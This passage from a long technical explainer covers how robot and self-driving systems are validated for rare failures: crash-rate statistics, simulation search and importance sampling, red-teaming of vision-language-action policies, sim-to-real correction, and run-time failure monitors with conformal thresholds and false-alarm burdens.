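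Only 22 per cent of the 736 incidents the researchers assessed passed or might have passed this test. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes 64 of these to Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the 4.06 that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives for human drivers. Sampling error alone puts the reduction between roughly 60 and 76 per cent, and the researchers' judgements about what counts as a crash add uncertainty that is harder to measure.

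IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results for all reportable crashes varied more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall figure may therefore be a poor predictor of Waymo's performance in a new city.

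The IIHS study is the best independent support for Waymo's claims, but it uses the mileage Waymo publishes. Other operators don't publish comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every incident report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

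Infobae reports Koopman's view that overall safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual cases. A low average crash rate can hide a serious problem in one uncommon situation, just as a million warehouse trials can miss one combination of conditions. For example, an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would not reveal if a car behaved badly only near road works.

Waymo collected almost all of this evidence by carrying passengers, so it could not have used the evidence to decide whether to start carrying them. The company treats the crash figures as a check on past decisions. Before it releases a new version, it relies on other tests and on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The warehouse company is in the same position with its first fleet, except that it has no comparable record from earlier robots.

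## Searching for rare failures in simulation

The warehouse company would need 180 million clean trials to support its announcement, and it can't run that many on real robots before the launch. A simulator is much faster. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports running 30,000 simulated pick-and-place trials in less than 14 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, 100 cards could complete 180 million trials in about five weeks, without endangering anyone.

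Simulating people, camera images and a large policy would take longer, and nearly all the trials would end without a failure. Testers therefore use search algorithms that steer the simulation towards failures. These algorithms have different aims, and a result that is useful for one aim can be misleading for another.

### Three aims

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. All three involve disturbances, which are things that testers can vary in the simulator but the robot can't control, such as sensor errors, the floor's friction and people's movements.

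Falsification searches for a single sequence of disturbances that makes the robot fail, however improbable that sequence is. Most-likely failure analysis searches for the most probable failure, so testers need a model of how probable each disturbance is. Failure probability estimation uses the same model to estimate how often the robot will fail overall.

Only the last of these gives the company the figure it needs. A falsification search may make a robot fail in 95 per cent of attempts even if the robot fails only once in a billion ordinary tasks. If the search finds nothing, the robot may be safe, or the search may have missed its failures. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to these methods lists as an open question how sure testers can be that a system is safe when they have found no failure.

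### Finding any failure

A search works best if it can tell a near miss from a comfortable pass. Testers therefore give each run a score, often the smallest distance between the robot and a person. Simulated annealing, a common search method, could use this score for the warehouse carrier as follows:

1. Choose a set of disturbances, such as a person's path and the friction of the floor. Run the simulation and record the smallest distance.
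2. Change the disturbances slightly at random and run it again.
3. If the carrier hits the person, stop and report the disturbances.
4. If the distance has shrunk, continue from the new disturbances. If it has grown by d metres, continue from them with probability e^(−βd), and otherwise return to the old ones.
5. Go back to step 2, gradually increasing β.

With β at 10 per metre, the search keeps 37 per cent of the changes that add 0.1 metres of distance, but fewer than 1 per cent of those that add half a metre. Keeping some of these changes helps the search get past points where every small change adds distance. For example, it may have to move a person's starting point further away, behind a cart, before it can find the path on which they step out too late for the carrier to stop.

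The method is much less efficient when failures come without warning. If the camera network detects a person well until a particular shadow falls across them, the distances in earlier runs don't indicate which shadow to try.

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more specialised search for vision-language-action policies. They call it red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They first let a policy do an ordinary LIBERO task and recorded where its gripper travelled, closed or moved back and forth. Then they put a hazardous or fragile object in one of those places and ran the task again. If nothing unsafe happened, they moved the object towards the point where the gripper had come closest to it, or had closed nearest to it. They repeated this up to ten times.

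The search produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9 per cent of runs for OpenVLA, the weakest of six policies, and in 95.5 per cent for π0.5. It succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when a single event, such as a collision, counted as unsafe, but only 66.1 per cent of the time when two events had to happen in a particular order. OpenVLA avoided these sequences especially well, but Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because it was bad at the tasks, since a robot that never picks up the first object can't go on to do something dangerous with it.

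These percentages measure how well the search works. They are not failure rates, because the researchers deliberately put the object where the gripper was likely to go. They defined hazards as damage to objects, the robot or its surroundings, and misuse of dangerous items, with no separate category for injuries to people. The results do show that the policies often failed to avoid an object in their way.

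*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies a similar search to object shapes. A vision-language model suggests which parts of an object to deform, and an optimiser looks for small deformations that make a policy fail. The search found severe failures in grasping, inserting parts and moving jointed objects. The warehouse company's list of factors includes a box's size and surface but not whether a corner is crushed, so a search like this could add such a factor to its covering arrays.

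### Finding the most likely failure

Suppose the carrier estimates a person's distance four times as it approaches. The random errors in these estimates are independent and, in a suitable unit, follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the four errors add up to more than 9.5, the carrier overestimates the distance so much that it brakes too late and hits the person.

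A falsification search might report a collision caused by one error of 9.5 and three of zero, which an engineer could reasonably dismiss as impossible. Four errors of about 2.4 would have the same effect and are about 500 trillion times as likely. Errors of that size are unusual but believable, and engineers would want to know that four in a row are enough to cause a collision.

Adaptive stress testing finds failures of this second kind. As Corso and colleagues describe, it scores a run by adding up the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, and applies a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The most probable sequence that causes a failure therefore scores highest. For normally distributed errors, the logarithm for an error of x standard deviations is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constants, the single large error scores −45.1 and the four moderate ones together score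 −11.3.

There are far too many sequences to try them all, so testers often use Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of disturbances:

1. Start at the beginning of the run and follow the branches that look most promising.
2. At the end of the branch, add a disturbance that the search has not tried there.
3. Complete the run, for example with random disturbances, and calculate its score.
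4. Use that score to update the value of every disturbance along the branch, then start again.

Researchers used this method to find failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system without seeing the simulator's internal state. According to Stanford AI Lab, they controlled the disturbances only through the seed of the random number generator. A manufacturer could therefore let an outside organisation search for failures without revealing how its product works.

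Developers can start by fixing the most likely failure, but they learn little about the total risk from finding it. A robot with 100,000 rare causes of failure, like robot B in the previous section, would be almost as dangerous after its developers removed the most likely one. The result also depends on the probabilities that testers assign to the disturbances. If they assume the four errors are independent when poor light tends to make all of them large at once, they will badly underestimate how likely the collision is.

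### Estimating a one-in-a-million risk

The carrier hits the person when x, the sum of four independent standard normal errors divided by two, is above 4.75. Because x is itself standard normal, the collision risk is easy to calculate and comes to about 1.02 per million runs.

Testers could estimate the collision rate by running the simulation with ordinary errors and counting the collisions. The relative error of their estimate would be about one divided by the square root of the number of collisions, so they would need about 100 collisions to reduce it to 10 per cent. If about one run in a million ends in a collision, that would take about 100 million runs.

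Importance sampling needs far fewer. The testers draw x from a bell curve centred on 4.75 instead of 0, so that about half of the runs end in a collision. They then give each collision a weight, which is the probability density of its x under ordinary conditions divided by its density in the test:

> weight = e^(11.28 − 4.75x)

A collision at x = 4.75 is given a weight of about 0.0000126, and one at x = 5.75 a weight of only 0.00000011, because errors that large are much rarer in ordinary use than in these runs. The sum of the weights divided by the number of runs estimates the true risk. About 540 runs now give a relative error of 10 per cent, roughly 180,000 times fewer than ordinary sampling would need.

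In this example we already knew where to centre the bell curve. When testers don't know, they can find the centre in stages with the cross-entropy method. They start by simulating runs with ordinary errors, take the tenth of runs that came closest to a collision, and move the centre of the bell curve to fit them. They then repeat this with the new curve, weighting the runs to allow for the change. Here the centre would move from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.8, where collisions are common.

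Multilevel splitting also works in stages, but without assuming a particular shape for the curve. For the carrier it would go like this:

1. Run 5,400 simulations with ordinary errors and keep the tenth that came closest to a collision. These have x above about 1.28.
2. Copy them until there are 5,400 again, and shift each copy at random in a way that respects the probabilities of the errors and keeps x above 1.28.
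3. Keep the closest tenth of these, which have x above about 2.33.
4. Continue in the same way through 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26 to 4.75.

One run in ten gets through each of the six stages, so the estimated risk is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. In the ideal case, estimating it with a relative error of 10 per cent takes 32,400 runs. Real searches need more, because copies of the same run resemble one another until the testers have shifted them several times. Splitting is less efficient than sampling from a well-placed bell curve, but Corso and colleagues say that it copes better with large numbers of disturbances.

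### A second kind of failure

Suppose the carrier has another fault. When x is below −5, the carrier greatly underestimates its distance to the person and brakes so hard that the box on top slides off and hits someone. Nobody suspected this fault, so the testers centered their bell curve at 4.75 to study late braking.

Ordinary errors cause this second failure in about 0.29 runs in a million, which brings the total risk to 1.30 in a million. The testers' 540 runs will still give an estimate of about 1.02, 22 per cent too low, because the chance that a given run has x below −5 is about one in 10²². Their results will be consistent with one another and the calculated error will be about 10 per cent, so they will have no warning that they missed the second failure.

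Corso and colleagues explain that the test distribution must give every failure some chance of occurring. The sampling method meets this formal requirement because a bell curve never reaches zero. If a run with x = −5 did occur, its weight would be about 1.6 quadrillion. That large weight makes the method correct on average, but the average is over more test campaigns than anybody could run.

An underestimate of 22 per cent might be tolerable, but the error can be much larger. If the box slid off whenever x was below −3, the true risk would be about 1,300 times the estimate, and the testers would see the same reassuring results.

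The testers can guard against this larger mistake by also doing some runs with ordinary errors, a combination that DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends and calls a defensive mixture. If half of the runs use ordinary errors, no weight can be greater than 2. A failure that begins at −3 would appear about once in every 740 ordinary runs, so the testers would soon discover it. The original failure, which begins at −5, would appear about once in every 3.5 million. The mixture therefore finds unexpected failures quickly if they are common, but it finds rare ones no faster than plain simulation.

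Alternatively, the testers could search more widely, using a bell curve centred on 0 but five times as wide as the ordinary one. About 3,250 runs would then cover both failures and estimate the total risk to within 10 per cent. This works well when there is only one disturbance. But if there were 20 independent disturbances, and the testers widened the curve for every one because they didn't know which mattered, they would need about 100 trillion runs, compared with 77 million for plain simulation.

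An efficient search therefore depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. It also can't vary anything the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulated box is fixed to the carrier, the search can't find errors that make it slide off.

### Learning from the robot's earlier mistakes

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method for deciding where to look for a learned controller's failures. A controller fails often while it is learning, and its developers can record the conditions. Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network on these records to predict how likely the robot was to fail from a given start, then used the predictions to choose starting conditions for testing the finished controller.

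They tested this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. These are the median numbers of runs needed to find one failure, across five versions of each controller, and the numbers needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability:

| Task | Method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
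| Find one failure | Predicted starts | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Predicted starts | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictions sped up finding a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,100, but estimating the failure rate by a factor of only 34. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to include every important kind of failure in the right proportion.

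The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 runs, and testing it from as many random starts would still have had more than a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. In another experiment, random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid, so it could not show which of those was best. Guided testing identified a version that was more than three times as reliable.

A simpler method is to repeat the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This often worked, but it found no failures for one humanoid that could still fall in random testing. The controller had learned to cope with those particular conditions without becoming safe in general. A company that tests its robot only on past failures could miss other failures in the same way.

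The predictions help only if the finished controller fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their method could underestimate the risk if the predictor gave some dangerous starts too low a probability. Because the humanoid failed fairly often, they could check their results by measuring its true failure rate in 20 million random simulations. An equally precise check at the warehouse company's target would take about 11 billion simulations.

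Feng and colleagues extended this approach to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash, and removed the uneventful moments from the training data. They used importance weights to correct for the unnatural driving, and reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also had a real automated car respond to simulated traffic on a test track, so they did not have to simulate the car's mechanics.

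The newer method that DNV describes adds an upper limit on the failure rate. A statistical model predicts which untested conditions are likely to be dangerous, and testers concentrate their runs near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then sample test conditions from a defensive mixture and calculate the limit at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 per cent. In simulations of a car following another car and of a quadrotor drone, this gave tighter limits than random testing. DNV says the limit is valid only if the simulator represents the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are right.

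### Mapping the failures of a robot arm

Kim's *ROBOGATE* experiments aimed instead to map the conditions under which a robot arm's success rate falls below 50 per cent. Kim varied eight conditions, including an object's weight, size and friction, the number of obstacles, and errors in the arm's joints. The first 20,000 runs, divided equally between two robot arms, covered the range of these conditions evenly. Kim then ran another 10,000 with one arm, a Franka Panda, under conditions where it had succeeded 30 to 70 per cent of the time.

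The results gave a formula for the friction the Franka needs to succeed half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

> friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

An object weighing 100 grams needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43. For one kilogram, the formula gives 0.82 but Kim's text gives 0.62, so anyone using the formula should check it against the data first.

Kim also fitted a model that predicts which runs will fail. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, the model assigns the failed run the higher risk 78 per cent of the time, up from 75.4 per cent before the extra 10,000 runs. This improvement may have little to do with where those runs were, because the lower figure appears to come from 10,000 runs and the higher from 20,000, and a model usually improves with more data.

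The map is most useful for deciding which objects to give the robot. It is much less informative about rare injuries, because a robot that succeeds half the time is very far from one that fails dangerously once in 60 million tasks. The controller was also a conventional program, and a learned one could have a much less regular boundary. With very slippery objects, the Franka's most common failure was running out of time. With high-friction objects it succeeded much more often, but its most common failure was a collision. A company that used the map only to increase its success rate might therefore be choosing conditions in which the remaining failures were more dangerous.

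### What simulators get wrong

Kim also tested seven learned policies on 68 simulated industrial tasks, and none completed any of them. One of the policies, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 97.65 per cent of LIBERO tasks after further training on them. The same trained network failed to grasp the object in all 68 runs of the industrial tasks, which used a different simulator.

Kim attributes this mainly to differences between the simulators. They render light, shadows and materials differently, which changes the camera images. They also calculate contact and friction differently, and a policy may have learned to rely on how one simulator does this. If two simulators differ this much, a policy that works in either could fail in a real warehouse.

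The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The scenes, objects and camera positions also changed, and *LIBERO-Plus* showed that such changes can make policies fail even within a single simulator. A policy that fails every task, even in standard lighting with the object in the centre, could also have been connected incorrectly, for example with its movements scaled by the wrong amount. A scripted controller completed all 68 tasks, so the tasks were possible. But it presumably didn't have to interpret camera images, so its success doesn't show that the policies received the images they needed. Kim, who works for the company AgentAI, has not yet compared the results with those from a real robot.

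Contact is difficult to simulate because small differences have large effects. Dust or a slight dent can determine whether a box slips from a gripper, but a simulator usually replaces these details with a single friction value. The simulated force of a brief collision depends on how the simulator models the stiffness of the two surfaces. This matters for safety limits based on contact force, because a simulated bump of 150 newtons might be 250 newtons in reality.

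Simulated people are probably the weakest part of a warehouse test. The pedestrian in Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash walked steadily in a straight line, but a real picker may stop, step back, reach past the robot or assume that it will give way. Testers can base a simulated person on recordings, but recordings made before the robot arrived can't show how people will respond to it.

A search algorithm also tends to find the simulator's own errors, because it looks for any disturbances that produce a failure. For example, an object that starts partly inside a table can shoot out when the simulation begins and cause a failure. Zhang and colleagues rejected positions in which objects overlapped or the scene collapsed. Subtler errors can get through such checks, so testers should repeat the important failures on a real robot, with a dummy in place of the person. This takes some laboratory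 time but exposes false alarms.

Simulation works well for some systems. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, trained controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor. They looked for safety violations in random simulated runs, retrained the controller on any they found, and repeated this until a new set of runs contained none. The controllers then outperformed several alternatives on real hardware, even under strong disturbances. But these machines obey fairly simple equations, and the controllers work from quantities such as position and speed. Curcio and colleagues also sampled starting conditions uniformly from a region, so their limit on the failure rate would not apply in a building where the worst starting conditions are the most common.

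### Correcting a simulator with real trials

If the company runs some trials both in the building and in the simulator, under conditions as similar as it can make them, it can measure how far the simulator is off and correct for it:

> corrected rate = simulated rate in all runs + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired runs

Each result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose 100,000 simulated runs have a near-miss rate of 2 per cent, and the company also does 500 paired runs, each carried out once in the building and once in the simulator. A near miss happens in both versions in eight pairs, only in the building in seven, and only in the simulator in two. The building therefore has five more near misses than the simulator across the 500 pairs, an average difference of 1 per cent. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 3 per cent.

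The 500 real trials alone would have given the same 3 per cent estimate, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. Adding the simulated runs narrows the interval to between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent, which would otherwise have required about 60 per cent more real trials. The benefit depends on how often the simulated and real results agree for individual trials. A simulator that produces near misses at the right average rate but in the wrong trials could make the estimate less precise.

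This works for near misses because they are common enough to appear in a few hundred trials, but dangerous failures are too rare. Suppose all 500 pairs end safely in both versions. By the 3/N rule, the real robot could still fail dangerously in up to 0.6 per cent of the tasks that look safe in the simulator, or up to 12,000 times a day across the planned fleet. To reduce this limit to the target by pairing alone, the company would need 180 million pairs, each including a real trial, so simulation would not reduce the number of real trials needed.

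The company can learn more from each pair by comparing measurements. Every trial in which the carrier brakes gives a stopping distance, even when nobody is near it. If the real distance is never more than 0.1 metres longer than the simulated one, the company can require an extra margin of 0.2 metres in the simulator. This assumes that the error doesn't become much larger in conditions the company hasn't paired. It could check this by pairing difficult conditions, such as a wet floor and a heavy load, but it would still be relying on engineering judgement about physics as well as a count of trials.

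### Learned world models as test beds

Building an accurate simulation of every customer's warehouse is slow, so researchers have begun to replace hand-built simulators with world models. A world model is a neural network trained on video to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. The robot's policy uses the predicted images to choose its next action, and so completes a whole task inside a generated video.

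Generated videos need what Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation, meaning that each generated run succeeds or fails as the real run would have. Without it, a policy can look better than it is because the video shows it succeeding at tasks it would fail in reality. They describe two ways of using people to check the videos. For GigaWorld-1, annotators rate long videos on a four-level scale that combines the robot's success with the video's faithfulness, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. In VeoEval, which tests policies in ordinary, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult conditions, a person judges whether each generated run succeeded.

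People are good at noticing when a box passes through a shelf or a gripper grows an extra finger. They are less likely to notice that a box slides a little too easily, or that a real gripper would have dropped it, so a video can look plausible and still show the wrong outcome. The only direct test is to run the same task on a real robot, but rare failures have the fewest real runs to compare against.

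Like learned controllers, world models can be wrong in situations missing from their training data. If the training videos contain thousands of successful grasps and no falling loads, the model may well generate another successful grasp when the box should fall. If the world model and the policy learned from the same recordings, they may share gaps, so the test would be least reliable in the situations where the policy most needs testing. For now, the company could reasonably use a world model to compare versions of its policy or to suggest situations for real trials, but it should not count the generated runs towards its 180 million.

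## Detecting during operation that the robot is about to fail

The million trials and the searches in simulation will both miss some dangerous conditions, which the robot will first meet in a customer's warehouse. The company can still limit the harm if it detects the trouble while the robot is working. A run-time monitor is a separate check that observes the robot in operation and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. The robot then needs a safe way to respond to the alarm, such as slowing down or lowering its load.

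Most monitors for learned policies calculate a score that should rise as failure becomes more likely, and raise the alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in what they base the score on.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check whether the robot's camera images and joint positions resemble those in its training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system that does this using only examples of success. Its most consistent version trains a second network to convert observations from successful demonstrations into numbers that look like standard random noise. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers, which tend to be larger when an observation is unfamiliar.

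Researchers tested a failure monitor with several scoring methods on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on a real two-armed Franka robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. With the best method in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. These figures slightly overstate what a company could expect, because it would have to choose its scoring method before seeing the results.

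An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested three simpler detectors that compare the current image with earlier images. In a simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box whose dimensions differed from those in training, and succeeded 41 per cent of the time. The detectors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful run.

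### Inconsistent plans and stalled tasks

Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. A policy might plan 16 movements and carry out eight, so the last eight of one plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. If the two plans differ greatly over those moments, the robot may be about to behave erratically.

These policies choose partly at random, so a single pair of plans can differ for harmless reasons, for example because there are two equally good ways round an obstacle. Agia's method therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the two sets:

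> score = sum of the distances between successive sets of plans since the start of the run

A robot can also fail while its plans agree, by standing still or by putting a box in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Agia used a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a video. The model, GPT-4o, received the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classified the robot as failing or not. When Agia gave it only a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure.

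Sentinel runs both checks and raises an alarm if either one does. These are the results for the box task with changed dimensions and for a real mobile robot pushing a chair:

| Task | Monitor | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (simulated) | Plan consistency | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Box (simulated) | Vision-language model | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
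| Box (simulated) | Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Chair (real) | Plan consistency | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Chair (real) | Vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Chair (real) | Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

In simulated conditions that mostly made the robots stall or drift off course, the consistency check caught only 44 per cent of failures. Sentinel caught 93 per cent, but raised false alarms in an extra 7 per cent of successful runs.

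The chair results come from only ten failed and ten successful runs. A monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all ten.

### The policy's internal features

A monitor can also use the numbers that a policy computes internally while choosing a movement. Gu, Ju and colleagues (*SAFE*, 2025) found that in some vision-language-action policies these numbers fell in the same region whenever the robot was failing, even on different tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise failure from the numbers in the policy's last internal layer. The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

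The monitor was meant to work on tasks it had never seen, since nobody can collect failures for every instruction a customer might give. It was judged by how often it gave a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one. A useless monitor would do so 50 per cent of the time. One version did so 81 per cent of the time on tasks from its training and 78 per cent on new ones, averaged over four combinations of policy and test suite in simulation.

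Failures were harder to detect on the real robot. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a Franka arm, and held back three of the tasks to test the monitors on. No monitor they tried scored above 64 per cent on these unseen tasks. They suggest this is because the real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common.

In the simulated tests, LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. A monitor that only counted seconds would therefore have appeared to detect failures perfectly. To prevent this, they compared runs of each task over the same length of time.

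### How much warning there is

The times in the table run from the start of the task to the alarm, so they don't show how long an operator or a fallback would have had to act before the failure. Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. In the examples Xu and colleagues describe, the alarm came as the nut slipped from the gripper or the hammer fell. Gu and colleagues had people mark when each failed run went wrong, and found that some alarms could come before that point.

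An alarm raised as the box falls is soon enough to call someone to pick it up, but too late to protect a person underneath. Computing time also delays the alarm. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, during which the warehouse carrier, at 1.5 metres per second, would travel 21 metres. The experiments were first published in 2024, and newer models may respond faster. When Xu and colleagues reproduced the consistency check with 256 sampled plans, it took 1.45 seconds at each step, during which the carrier would travel about 2.2 metres. Their own score took about 0.04 seconds.

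### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A low threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. All four research groups set it with conformal prediction, which uses the scores from successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Collect M successful runs in the conditions where the robot will work.
2. Calculate the monitor's score throughout each run and keep the highest value.
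3. Choose the share of successful runs, α, in which a false alarm is tolerable.
4. Sort the M highest values from smallest to largest and use the one in position k as the threshold:

> k = (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and α at 5 per cent, k is 95. Suppose the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions. When that run's highest score is ranked with the 99 earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent.

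The number of successful runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the company can guarantee. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5 per cent takes at least 19 successful runs. Agia had ten for the chair task, which can support a limit of 9 per cent at best. The guarantee holds only on average over the sets of runs that the company might have collected. Even with 99 runs, there is about a 5 per cent chance that a threshold set for 5 per cent will give false alarms in more than 9 per cent of successful runs.

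A single threshold is crude if scores normally rise at certain moments, such as when the gripper closes. Xu and colleagues therefore let it vary with time. They use half of the successful runs to find the average score μ(t) at each moment and its usual spread s(t). For each run in the other half, they find the largest rise above the average, measured in units of the spread, and they choose a multiple h that all but a share α of these runs stay below:

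> threshold at time t = μ(t) + h × s(t)

Suppose h is 1.2. If the average score is 4 with a spread of 2 while the robot grips a box, the threshold is 6.4. If the average is 2 with a spread of 1 while the robot carries the box, the threshold is 3.2. A score of 5 raises an alarm while the robot is carrying the box but is normal while it is gripping it.

### What the guarantee covers

If new runs resemble the calibration runs, conformal prediction limits how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses failures. With the false-alarm limit set at 5 per cent, a monitor that scored runs at random would satisfy the guarantee and catch only 5 per cent of failures. Agia points out that guaranteeing a detection rate would require calibrating on failed runs as well.

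These experiments also count a run as successful whenever the robot finished its task, and Fan and colleagues showed that many such runs break safety limits. If the warehouse company calibrates the monitor on every completed delivery, the monitor will treat near misses as normal. The company should first remove the runs in which its own safety measurements show a near miss.

The guarantee also stops applying when conditions change. Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to unseen ones. On three of five benchmarks, their monitor raised more false alarms than the chosen limit. Xu and colleagues had a worse result on their real robot when they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds from ordinary conditions, most of their methods did worse, and some marked nearly all successful runs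 as failures. Some of those successes were slow and jerky, so the alarms were partly justified. New thresholds based on successes in the changed conditions helped, but a company can collect those successes only after it knows what has changed.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare the monitor for change in advance. They retrained and recalibrated SAFE with extra runs that included distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions, then tested it under larger changes. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were real, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. These are averages over nine settings of α, from 10 to 90 per cent:

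| Policy and setting | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real Franka arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra runs helped in every case, but for π0 on the real arm the improved monitor still scored below a monitor that always raises an alarm. The average also includes settings that tolerate false alarms in most successful runs. With α at 10 per cent, SAFECAST scored 0.30 for π0. The always-alarm score implies that about 58 per cent of the runs failed. If SAFECAST's alarms were at least as accurate as random ones, it caught only about a fifth of those failures.

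More variety did not reliably solve the problem. When Rajaprakash and colleagues used runs with new lighting, table surfaces and sentence structures, the monitor generally did worse than when the runs had only distracting objects and simple rewording. They acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

### When almost every alarm is false

Failures were common in all these experiments. A robot ready for sale should fail much less often, so a much larger share of alarms would be false even if the monitor worked equally well.

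Suppose the warehouse robot fails, usually harmlessly, once in 10,000 tasks. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful tasks, which would be a good result compared with the experiments above. In a million tasks, the robot fails 100 times. The monitor catches 90 of these failures and misses ten, but it also raises about 50,000 false alarms during the 999,900 successful tasks, so only about one alarm in 557 is real.

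The planned fleet, at two million tasks a day, would produce about 100,000 alarms daily. If a remote operator took 30 seconds to check each one, the company would need about 104 operators a day, each working an eight-hour shift. Each would check about 960 alarms per shift and find one or two real ones. Someone working beside a single robot would see about ten alarms a day, and a real one roughly every eight weeks.

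People in that position would probably start to dismiss alarms without checking them, since 99.8 per cent would be false. Managers might raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off, much as Uber delayed its car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

Some research systems explicitly limit the burden on human supervisors. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, but only within a budget for human interventions. Sirius-Fleet, which monitors a group of robots, relaxes its thresholds as the policies improve. A budget keeps the workload manageable, but real failures that rank below the cut-off get no attention.

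For half the alarms to be real while still detecting the same share of failures, the company would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 11,000 successful tasks. It has enough successful trials to calibrate an alarm threshold that strict. But a much higher threshold will also miss more failures, and the strictest setting in the *SAFECAST* tests still allowed false alarms in 2 per cent of successful runs.

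A second monitor can help, depending on how the company combines the two. If each has the same error rates and their errors are independent, a million tasks give these results:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 90 | 10 | 50,000 | 1 in 557 |
| Either monitor | 99 | 1 | 97,500 | 1 in 986 |
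| Both monitors | 81 | 19 | 2,500 | 1 in 32 |

The company could use the either-monitor rule for minor responses, such as slowing down for a few seconds, and call a person only when both monitors raise an alarm. False alarms matter much less if they only delay work by a few seconds. But the calculation assumes that the monitors' errors are independent, which is hard to justify for two networks trained on the same data.

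### Will the monitor miss what the policy misses?

The main objection to learned monitors is that they may fail in the same conditions as the policy. Suppose the company's training images include nobody kneeling, and the policy's internal features for a kneeling worker in dark clothes look much like those for an empty aisle. The policy keeps driving, and a monitor that uses those features also misses the worker. A monitor that compares successive plans finds no disagreement either, because every plan is to drive straight ahead.

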